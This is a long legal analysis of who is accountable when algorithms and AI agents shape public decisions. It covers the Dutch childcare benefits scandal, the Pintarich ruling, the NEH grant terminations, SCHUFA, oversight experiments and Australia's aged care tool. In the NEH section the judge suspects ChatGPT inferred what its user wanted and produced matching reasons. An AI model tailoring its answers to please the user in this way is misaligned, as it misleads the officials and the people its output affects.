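Removing the nationality indicator would have made the checks fairer without making the recovery rule less harsh. Likewise, in a chain of AI agents, retraining the agent that selects cases would not change a harsh rule that another agent applies afterwards.

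Scholars also disagree about whether the law or its application was at fault. Some argue that a "draconic" statute led to the scandal, while others argue that the statute always allowed the tax authority and judges to act proportionately. The 2019 judgments support the second view, although a hardship clause would have made leniency much harder to refuse.

### What the inquiries found

The 2020 committee concluded that the legislature, the tax authority and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. Its findings on ministers depended on what each had known and failed to ask:

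- Frans Weekers started the tougher approach to benefit fraud. Weekers had heard about very large recoveries but did not know that officials were stopping payments to whole groups or how readily they alleged intent.
- Eric Wiebes, who succeeded Weekers in 2014, supported reclaiming only the unpaid contribution and offered to raise it with the social affairs minister, but then forgot. Officials did not remind Wiebes after their colleagues at Social Affairs had resisted the change.
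- Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, received letters from parents and warnings from officials, but concentrated on childcare quality and a new funding system.
- Menno Snel, who replaced Wiebes in October 2017, took CAF 11 for an isolated case until 2019. Snel let forced debt collection continue in similar cases until parliament objected that November.

Ministers were often badly informed. In March 2017 a legal specialist in the benefits division told its managers that they had made mistakes in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents. The managers did not follow the advice, and nobody told Wiebes. Six months later Wiebes assured parliament that there was no sign of unnecessary harm to parents, an answer he later called "idiotic".

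The committee described a culture in which people marked out their own part of the job and nobody took moral responsibility for the whole. This is an example of Thompson's problem of many hands. Ignorance is still a weak excuse for ministers who had received warnings and did not ask how many other parents were affected.

*Blind voor mens en recht* (Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, 2024), the report of a second and broader inquiry into fraud policy, was more critical of parliament itself. It found that MPs had passed poor laws, failed to repair them and, along with journalists, driven the demand for toughness. In 2013, for example, both chambers unanimously approved harsher anti-fraud legislation although the Council of State had warned about claimants' legal certainty and access to justice. Individual MPs, however, later helped to expose the scandal.

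The 2024 inquiry also found that the agencies had acted unlawfully and that administrative judges had known about the devastating results and ignored them. The Council of State's account of itself was less severe. The inquiry recommended moving the highest administrative court out of the Council of State, and warned that the same thing could happen again because the underlying patterns remained.

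### Resignation, fines and prosecution

Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after *Unprecedented Injustice* appeared. By resigning, the ministers answered for the scandal collectively, but this did not settle how much blame each of them deserved. Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister.

In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million: €750,000 for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, €1 million for the nationality indicator, and €1 million for using nationality in searches for organised fraud. The regulator set the amounts partly in response to false statements by the head of the tax authority, who had told it in July 2017 that the benefits division held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The tax authority did not correct this until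 April 2019. In April 2022 the regulator imposed a further fine of €3.7 million for the FSV register, which had no legal basis and contained incorrect data, according to Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023).

The €2.75 million penalty was imposed on the minister's office, which was legally responsible for the data, and not on any official who chose an indicator or applied a label. In January 2021, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority over the scandal, according to a Trouw headline cited by Amnesty International. The 2024 inquiry recommended making the government legally accountable for discriminatory acts.

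Regulators have kept pressing the tax authority to change how it selects people. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) records an August 2025 request that the authority plan tests of its selection tools against data protection law. The authority was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

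### How many victims were there?

Published totals differ mainly because they count different groups.

| Number | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 232 families | Families in the national ombudsman's 2017 report on CAF 11 | 2020 committee |
| 287 parents | Parents in the compensation scheme for CAF 11 | 2020 committee |
| 25,000–35,000 people | Everyone given the intent label from 2012 to 2019, rightly or wrongly | 2020 committee |
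| About 26,000 people | Estimate of those wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters from 2012 to 2018 | Bouwmeester |
| 42,000 parents and caregivers | Those who had come forward as victims by mid-2021 | Amnesty International |
| About 70,000 children | Children covered by compensation in June 2021 | Amnesty International |

The government examined a sample of the labels and found 94% unjustified by the standards of 2020. Applied to all the labels, that rate implies between 23,500 and 32,900 people, a range that includes the estimate of 26,000. Some labels were found unjustified because officials had not properly recorded or explained their reasons, so the percentage does not prove that 94% of the parents were innocent. The 42,000 who came forward can include people who suffered under the all-or-nothing rule but never received the label. The FSV register also covered suspected tax fraud, so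 its total is not a count of this scandal's victims.

Compensation began with the smallest group, the 287 CAF 11 parents, 280 of whom had received their money by 24 December 2019. A year later the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) includes the decision to pay a fixed sum quickly. By June 2021, 19,000 people had received €30,000 or more, but the procedure was so complicated that others faced years of waiting. These figures are too old to show how many claims remained open in 2026. Amnesty International objected that the fixed sum offered no specific redress for discrimination.

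Some of the harm reached children directly. *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025) covers children from affected families who were taken into care, and lists damaged relationships with their parents among the lasting effects.

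## Who, in law, made the decision?

The Robodebt and Dutch inquiries could criticise anyone who had contributed to the harm. A court hearing a challenge to one decision usually considers the narrower question of which person or office held the legal power to decide, and whether they really used it. If someone else decided, the decision can be unlawful even when the result was sensible.

Judges developed these rules for ministers and clerks, and have since applied them to letter templates, credit scores and a chatbot. None of the rulings below concerns a chain of AI agents, so any conclusion about one is an inference.

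### How a power passes to other people

A minister or tax commissioner who holds a statutory power cannot consider every case personally, so the law lets other people do it in two main ways.

Under delegation, the office-holder transfers the power to someone else, usually because the statute allows it, and the delegate then makes the decision. The Carltona principle works differently. It is named after a 1943 English case in which an official had requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal held that a minister's officials act in the minister's name, so their decision is legally the minister's own. The court reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform personally and that they answer to Parliament for the officials they choose.

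Delegation can be combined with authority to act in another person's name. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the statute gave the Commissioner of Taxation the power to waive interest on unpaid tax. The Commissioner had delegated that power to a deputy commissioner, and an officer in Hobart had authority to use it in the deputy's name, so a court could trace the power from one person to the next.

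Neither the Carltona principle nor a power to delegate to a person clearly extends to software. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns public bodies not to assume that either does, because legislators often had no such systems in mind. Sales sees less difficulty when an official actively makes the decision with help from AI than when nobody takes part in individual cases.

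The volume of work that justified relying on officials in *Carltona* also justifies relying on AI agents. The case's reasoning about accountability to Parliament is harder to transfer. A minister could answer to Parliament for choosing a bad agent, just as for choosing a bad official. But an official also owes legal duties personally, can refuse an unlawful instruction, and can explain their reasoning under oath, while courts do not now recognise an AI agent as having any of these duties or abilities.

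### Laws that treat a computer's decision as an official's

Australia has dealt with part of the problem by statute. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the Secretary of the department may arrange for the use of computer programs, under the Secretary's control, for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. The law then treats the program's decision as the Secretary's. The Business Names Registration Act 2011 has a similar provision.

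Provisions like these ensure that someone is the decision-maker, but they do not make the decision lawful. Robodebt notices would still have lacked the evidence they needed.

The words "under the Secretary's control" may not cover an agent that chooses its own steps. The Secretary can approve a conventional program's rules in advance and know that the software will follow them. With an agent, the Secretary can set its permissions and turn it off, but cannot know beforehand which records it will search or how it will interpret a gap in them. The company that supplies the underlying model may also change it. The wording would allow a court to accept the power to limit and stop the agent as control, or to require the Secretary to know how the agent reaches its conclusions.

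Provisions for correcting mistakes have a similar weakness. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister replace a computer's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the program "was not functioning correctly". That wording fits a broken program fairly well, but it is less clear that it covers the residence-checking agent's false report in the invented housing case, because language models are prone to such errors even when nothing has broken.

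### *Pintarich*: a letter without a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. In December 2014, after telephone conversations with the officer handling the request, Pintarich received a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January. The letter described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. He borrowed from a bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time.

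The tax office then pursued the rest of the interest. The officer, Ian Celantano, explained that he had typed information into a template for bulk letters and had not read the letter before it went out. The sentence about interest should not have been there. Celantano had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to waive so much.

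Two of the three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant but still ruled for the tax office. In their view, a decision to waive interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was the outward act, but nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed. They accepted that this might seem unfair, and thought it would rarely happen.

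Justice Kerr dissented. An official with authority had sent a letter in the ordinary course of the job, and any reader would have taken it for a decision. Kerr thought it would upset basic principles of administrative law if an agency could later disown such a letter because it did not match the official's thinking at the time. He also warned that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when software can make complex decisions without human thought.

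The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, a commentary by the law firm Sladen Legal. The majority's view therefore stands, although the judges presented it as a general description of decision-making that might not suit every legal context.

Kerr's position is better than the majority's when agencies use AI agents. A template could misstate an official's intentions only in sentences someone had already written into it, but a drafting agent can produce a new misstatement in any letter. The majority's assurance that the problem would be rare is therefore no longer very persuasive. The majority's rule would also let an agency rely on its own failure to read the letters it sends.

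The rule could also work against the agency. If the official in the housing case approved 200 letters without considering any claim individually, the claimant could argue that nobody had decided to stop the benefit and that it was still payable. The trial judge in *Pintarich* described deciding as turning one's attention to the application and the reasons for it, which is difficult to do in 18 seconds. The council would reply that approving the batch was a mental process. *Pintarich* does not settle how much thought is enough, because Celantano had given the waiver no thought at all.

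### The humanities grants

In April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars and institutions lost grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency. The termination letters bore the name of the agency's acting chair, but a court later found that two staff members from another office had made the decisions, partly by asking ChatGPT.

Congress gave the agency's chair the power to award grants, normally after a recommendation from a council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities. The agency almost never took back a grant it had awarded. An official who had worked there for about two decades could recall only a couple of terminations.

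In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities rated existing grants as high, medium, low or "not applicable". In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office under the president whose official role was to advise agencies. Neither had experience in government or with grants. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct what they did.

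Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he turned to those that staff had marked "not applicable". For each one, he gave ChatGPT a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and be under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

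ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. It also answered yes for an anthology of Holocaust fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, and for a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps, on the grounds that the plan promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

Fox merged these answers with the staff ratings in a list that had a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told the acting chair, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had written any of it. On 1 April McDonald objected by email that some of the rationales showed no connection to DEI, and that those projects should continue. But he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the objection. Fox sent the termination notices from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at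 the bottom. McDonald presumed that DOGE staff had typed it. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

The government argued in court that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had decided. McDonald testified to being "the final decider". On 7 May 2026 McMahon rejected this argument because the documents overwhelmingly contradicted it. DOGE had drawn up the lists, overruled the chair and written the letters, and McDonald could not explain why some grants survived when similar ones did not. McMahon called the chair's signature "a fig leaf". Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants, and a presidential order could not give it that power. The terminations were therefore *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the legal powers of those who made them. They also violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection.

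The government suggested that any discrimination against particular viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied, in a passage reproduced on the SDNY Blog, that "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and chosen the criterion. McMahon also suspected, though the ruling did not depend on it, that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and produced reasons to match. That is plausible, but the opinion cites no test of it, and a question as broad as "relate at all" would have produced many positive answers anyway.

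The evidence about who made the decision emerged only because the plaintiffs pressed for it. In 2025, the same judge had concluded that they were not yet likely to succeed in arguing that DOGE lacked authority. The government's original record of the decision contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After the court ordered a fuller record, the government produced about 3,700 more.

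MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the terminations. The case has since gone to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the court is considering the equal protection issue. Even if the ruling survives, a district court's decision does not bind other courts.

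The ruling's method is its most useful part for chains of agents. McMahon examined who had set the criteria, who could overrule whom, and who could explain the outcome, rather than relying on the signature. But the facts were extreme, because Fox and Cavanaugh came from outside the agency and the official with the legal power had objected in writing. The official in the housing case works for the council, may well have authority to decide claims, and has not objected.

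ChatGPT also did far less than an agent would. It answered one question at a time, and people decided what happened next. If an agent had been told only to find grants that conflicted with the president's priorities, and had devised its own criteria, the government would not have written those criteria. But the government would still have chosen the agent, set the goal and acted on the results. Those facts should be enough to attribute the agent's work to the government, although McMahon did not have to decide this.

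### When an earlier score is already the decision

European data protection law has a different way of looking beyond who signed a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

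In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited an apparent loophole in the word "solely". An organisation could let software produce a score, ask a person to act on it, and argue that the person had decided. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score, the company gave only a general explanation. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

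The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender would owe the applicant an explanation it could not give, while SCHUFA would have the information but no duty to provide it.

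This reasoning could apply even to an agent early in the chain. In the housing case, if officials nearly always accept recommendations based on a single warning, the claimant could argue that the real decision came from the residence-checking agent. The argument would be strongest if another public body or a company ran that agent, as with SCHUFA and the lender. It would be weaker if the council ran every agent itself, because the organisation that stops the benefit would also hold the information behind it.

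*SCHUFA* is harder to apply when a decision rests on several outputs. A lender can draw strongly on one score, but an official who receives six agents' findings, none of them conclusive, may not draw strongly on any one of them, even though software did nearly all of the work. It would make more sense to ask how far the official relied on the chain as a whole, though the court has not said whether that is the right test.

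Britain has moved to a more permissive version of the rule. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Article 22C of the UK GDPR has applied since 5 February 2026. When a significant decision about someone is based solely on automated processing, that person must be able to get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result.

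Much therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement. The UK legislation requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, but it sets no minimum time or level of scrutiny. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it, because it was decided after the UK left the EU. The council in the housing case would probably argue that its official was meaningfully involved. If the council is right, the batch approval means the claimant loses the special safeguards and has to rely on ordinary public law.

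### Is an official's signature enough?

Under ordinary public law, a person who holds a discretionary power must exercise it themselves, not just sign off on someone else's decision. In the *Lavender* case of 1970, a company had applied to extract sand and gravel from farmland. The English planning minister had a policy of refusing such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. The planning minister signed the refusal, but the court quashed it because the agriculture minister had effectively made the decision.

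The council's settings in the housing case could have a similar effect if officials treat every recommendation to stop payment as final. An agent's warning would then determine the result, just as the agriculture minister's objection did. A council may have a general policy, but it must remain willing to consider exceptions. This duty matters most where the official has discretion. If the law requires the benefit to stop once a claimant has moved abroad, the official's task is to establish the facts, and the stronger complaint is that nobody properly checked them.

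Sales suggests that using automation could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show that their oversight was meaningful rather than token, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data. The housing official never saw the travel record itself, so would struggle to meet the last condition.

Experiments on human oversight have mixed results on whether officials correct bad advice. The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare tool, which displayed some wrong scores because of a technical fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. The workers had other information about each family, which could help them notice when a score did not fit.

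Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one of the earlier experiments, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually careful.

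Other results are worse. In 2025, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the system was wrong, people judged less accurately if they saw its answer before forming their own view than if they saw it afterwards.

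The last finding is especially relevant when a chain ends with a drafting agent, because the official sees the finished letter before forming a view. None of these experiments tested people on batches of finished letters, so the size of the effect in real casework is unknown. But the official also has less independent information than the call workers in Allegheny County, which is another reason to expect more missed errors.

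Records of how often officials reject recommendations are, by themselves, of little help in judging whether oversight works. Suppose an official rejects two letters in a batch of 200. If only those two were wrong, the official caught every error. If ten were wrong, eight people lost money they were entitled to. The rejection rate is 1% in both cases. A council could tell the difference by having someone independently recheck a random sample, or by secretly adding cases with known errors and counting how many the official catches.

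An AI error passed through several people in a case involving West Midlands Police. In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. The police had given the group a report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, initially told MPs that the force had not used AI, then admitted in January 2026 that the reference to it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

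The police inspectorate found that the false match was one of several inaccuracies, and that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support a ban, so Copilot was only part of the problem. A force that wanted to justify the ban had little incentive to check a detail that helped its case, and the advisory group had little reason to doubt a police report. Guildford retired that month, after the home secretary declared no confidence in him. He was answerable for the report, though nobody suggested he had typed the query himself.

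### The duty to check the system

An official can hold the right power, use it personally and still act unlawfully by deciding with too little information. In English law, this rule comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, although its predecessor had agreed to replace them. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, especially since teachers were threatening not to co-operate, so he ordered it to carry out the old plan.

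The House of Lords held that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock examined whether the education secretary had asked the right question, namely whether the council was acting unreasonably, and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could run an adequate selection process without the teachers' help.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, this duty covers the AI system as well as the facts of the case. The authority should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is, and should inquire further the more it depends on the system. For the housing claim, the council would need to know whether the claimant had travelled, and also have some idea of how often the travel database loses return journeys and what the residence-checking agent does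 when one is missing.

The argument fits the original case well because the education secretary knew about one obstacle but did not find out how serious it was. An authority that knows AI systems make mistakes but never measures them is in a similar position. The argument also puts the duty on the authority as a whole, which is fairer than expecting each official to investigate a language model while handling letters. A specialist team could test the system and tell officials which findings to distrust.

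The weakness is that courts rarely find a breach. As Huq explains, later judgments leave the choice of what to investigate mainly to the authority. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. A council that ran a few tests before launching its agents might therefore meet the duty, even if the tests were poor.

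Paul Craig, a scholar of English administrative law, doubts that this standard is demanding enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because when officials rely heavily on a system, information about its reliability is central to a rational decision.

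Their disagreement would matter most if the authority had done some testing but not much. If the council had never tested its agents, the claimant might win under either approach. If it had tested them on 50 straightforward claims, none with a missing travel record, a court applying the usual standard could easily decide that how much to test was for the council to judge. Craig's approach would let the court ask whether the tests were good enough for a decision that could lead to someone losing their home. His approach is better for chains of agents, because an authority can change a prompt, a model or a data source after testing and keep relying on results that no longer describe the system it uses.

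## What can an appeal examine, and what can it change?

The claimant in the invented housing case complains that the council got the facts wrong and that it relied on a chain of agents that was liable to get them wrong. Merits review works well for correcting factual errors but usually leaves the chain unchanged. Judicial review can examine the chain's design, but only on particular grounds, and a claimant who wins may still get a new decision from the same agents.

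### Grounds for a challenge

Merits review decides the case afresh, so the claimant doesn't need to find a legal flaw. Carney explains that an Australian tribunal stands "in the shoes" of the original decision-maker. It can depart from government policy if there are strong reasons to in the particular case, but it has to apply the same legislation.

In judicial review, the court looks for errors such as these:

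- Error of law: the decision-maker misread the statute or applied a test that it does not contain.
- Irrelevant considerations: the decision-maker relied on something the statute excludes, or ignored something it requires.
- Fettering of discretion: the decision-maker had a choice but followed a policy so rigidly that no exception was possible.
- Lack of evidence: nothing available to the decision-maker could support a finding that the decision needed. Robodebt's averaged debts had this fault.
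- Irrationality: the decision fell outside the range of reasonable responses.
- Procedural unfairness: the person had no fair chance to answer the case against them, or did not receive reasons that the law required.

In the United States, federal courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious". This includes action where the agency relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem. In *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026), Arvind Salem describes an Arkansas algorithm that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A federal agency could hardly defend that result under this standard.

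The table applies these grounds to the housing claim.

| Link in the chain | What went wrong | Can merits review reach it? | Can judicial review reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | The travel database lacks the return journey | Yes. The tribunal can accept the boarding pass | Sometimes. A wrong record is rarely a ground by itself, but the claimant can argue lack of evidence |
| Match | The income check found another person's earnings | Yes. Payslips can disprove the match | Often, for lack of evidence, irrelevant considerations, or unfairness if the claimant could not respond |
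| Rule written into software | Either warning is enough for a recommendation to stop payment | For this claimant only. The tribunal can ignore the setting but cannot change it | Yes, for error of law if the statute requires proof, or fettering if officials never make exceptions |
| Model output | An agent turned a missing record into "the claimant is abroad" | Yes. The tribunal makes its own finding | Usually only through the final decision, for lack of evidence or irrationality |
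| Drafted reasons | The letter presents both warnings as facts | Yes. The tribunal gives its own reasons | Yes, for unfairness, if the law requires reasons |
| Official's approval | The official approved 200 letters together | Yes. The tribunal's decision replaces it, however careless it was | Yes, for fettering or failure to exercise the power personally |

A US federal court would consider most of the faults in the last column under the arbitrary and capricious standard.

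Judicial review is most useful against the rule written into the software. If a court holds that one unverified warning cannot justify stopping a benefit, the council must change the setting for everyone. A tribunal is better suited to the missing journey. It can deal with the problem in minutes, while a court may have little interest in a boarding pass that the council never saw.

The model's output is the hardest part of the chain for a court to assess. Sales suggests that the court ask whether the human decision-maker considered the following: whether the system's inputs have a justifiable connection to the decision, how accurately it performs in real use, what it leaves out, and how uncertain its predictions are. Few caseworkers could judge these matters, so in practice the court would be judging the council's central testing of its agents.

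Courts distrust reasons that an authority gives only after someone has challenged its decision, because the authority may be inventing a justification. Sales would be more flexible about later explanations of automated decisions, but would still want courts to examine them carefully. A drafting agent's letter is harder to assess. It arrives on the day of the decision, so it looks like a record made at the time, but the agent may never have had access to the records behind the recommendation. The letter's date is therefore weak evidence that its reasons are the true ones.

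### Why winning may change little

A tribunal can restore one claimant's benefit but leave others with the same problem to bring their own appeals, as happened with Robodebt. Australia has since given its tribunal ways to report recurring problems, but in Britain such feedback is "virtually non-existent", according to the legal scholar Gráinne McKeever, whom Carney cites.

Some steps in a chain may not count as decisions. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), the High Court of Australia held that a reviewable decision is generally a final or operative outcome, which excludes most steps before it. The claimant in the housing case can wait for the benefit to stop and then challenge the residence check as part of that decision. The rule is more harmful if an agency never issues a final decision. Human Services delayed or refused to make formal decisions on some Robodebt debts,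 which kept people from reaching the tribunal.

Carney would widen the definition to cover some tools but not all. Carney thinks a tool that assigns jobseekers to a type of employment service should be reviewable, because the assignment affects whether they can meet the conditions of their benefit. A tool that only picks cases for a fraud investigation should not be, because a human investigator also has to choose where to start. This distinction makes sense only if being selected has no consequences of its own. The Dutch tax authority stopped parents' payments as soon as its risk model selected them, so those parents would have needed a right to challenge the selection itself.

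Judges are also wary of technical disputes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens on an air pollution dispute: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." English judicial review normally proceeds on written evidence, without cross-examination, and the court relies on the authority to explain itself candidly. Courts do allow expert evidence when a claimant alleges a serious technical error, and Sales expects challenges to automated decisions to qualify. But it is unsettled whether a claimant would have to prove that the whole system was flawed, which would be far beyond most people on housing benefit, or only that it failed in one case.

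In England, a claimant must also normally start judicial review promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds arise. Sales notes that lawyers would have to gather technical details and brief experts in that time. A claimant who received an ordinary letter from a council may not suspect that agents were involved until the deadline has passed. The court can extend the deadline if the claimant persuades it to.

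### Australia's aged care algorithm

All of this assumes that an official or a tribunal is allowed to disagree with the software, which the law appears to prevent in decisions about home care for older Australians.

The Integrated Assessment Tool sets the level of government funding for a person's home care. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, and it contains no AI agents. Like the housing chain, though, it sits between someone who gathers information and an official who issues the result.

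The government began developing the tool in 2020 and tried an early version in 2022, with actors playing older people. At that stage assessors could override the result. In a three-month trial from April 2023, the department collected 22,002 real assessments to build its classification system. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data, and its report is in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of released emails and documents. The consultants mainly considered whether the data could support a system running alongside human funding decisions, and had no mandate to examine whether it would work well enough to remove the human. The government nevertheless decided, before its 2024–25 budget, that assessors would lose the override.

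Under the process in place since 1 November 2025, an assessor visits or telephones the older person and records answers about their health and daily life. The assessor may also use up to 11 clinical measures, such as those for mobility or memory. The algorithm then assigns a funding level. Notes that the assessor types into free-text boxes help with the later care plan but do not affect that level. Assessors can still override the outcome to recommend certain short-term care or a permanent place in a care home, but they cannot move someone up a level of ongoing home support.

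The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has given different accounts of who decides. An internal email from October 2025 describes officials called assessment delegates as making the decision. The department's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025) lists the same decision as automated. Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing what the delegates were for if they could not change the result. An official, Julia Atkinson, replied that they decide to run the algorithm and confirm that the information describes the person accurately, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

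This arrangement removes the strongest argument in the housing case. A delegate who always follows the algorithm is not fettering a discretion, because on the government's account the law gives them none over the funding level. The arrangement also differs from Robodebt, to which critics including Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, have compared it. Robodebt's averaging conflicted with the Social Security Act, whereas the aged care legislation requires officials to use a set method.

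People have nonetheless asked for reviews in large numbers. There were 989 requests between November 2025 and mid-2026, against 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year under the old system, as Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. By early June the department had finalised 606:

- Reviewers upheld 92 decisions.
- They changed or set aside 132.
- Applicants withdrew 215 requests.
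- The department found that 102 had no legal standing.

These add up to only 541, so the outcome of the other 65 is unclear. Reviewers upheld or changed 224 decisions, and they changed a high proportion of them, 59%. The algorithm was not necessarily wrong in each of those cases, because a reviewer might have corrected an assessor's answer or changed how urgently someone should receive help.

#### Can a reviewer do more than run the tool again?

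An appeal probably cannot change the funding level set by the algorithm. According to *Reviewing decisions*, an official guide from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, an internal reviewer has 90 days to uphold, change or replace a decision. An applicant who is still unhappy can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The guide's example concerns a woman whose priority category changes from medium to high, but the guide does not specify whether anyone may reject the algorithm's funding level.

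Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024, as the department's emails summarise it, requires officials to classify people by the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. A tribunal takes the officials' place, so it would have to use the same method. It could find that an assessor had recorded someone's mobility wrongly, and have the algorithm process the corrected answer. If the correct answers produced an unsuitable result, it apparently could not choose a higher level. If this restriction were only in the assessors' manual, the tribunal could treat it as policy and depart from it for strong reasons.

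This is an inference from how the powers work together, and a tribunal could read the rules differently. A court could also strike down the rules if it found that the Act did not authorise them. But if the rules are valid, an official who follows the algorithm makes no error of law.

The government's plans support the narrower reading. It expects to introduce a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). It would have little need for this route if reviewers could already depart from the algorithm.

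#### The government's defence

The department defends the tool by arguing that human discretion was unfair. Greg Pugh, another official, told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20% to 25% of home care packages at the highest level, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Some people received more than they needed, and A$4 billion in funding went unspent.

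A gap that wide is a problem, even if differences in age and health explain part of it. It is a good reason to give assessors a common starting point and make them justify any departure, but a weaker reason to ban departures, because an algorithm that treats people consistently can still misjudge an unusual illness every time. The tool repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help, and in June 2026 the government gave them a separate priority pathway.

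Critics also object to how the tool combines its clinical measures. Each may be reliable alone, but their errors accumulate, according to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*. If an assessment used all 11 measures and each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. Validating each measure separately is therefore not enough. The remaining 43% is the chance of at least one error, not the share of people who would get the wrong funding level, because not every error would change the level.

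#### The Ombudsman and the search for an override

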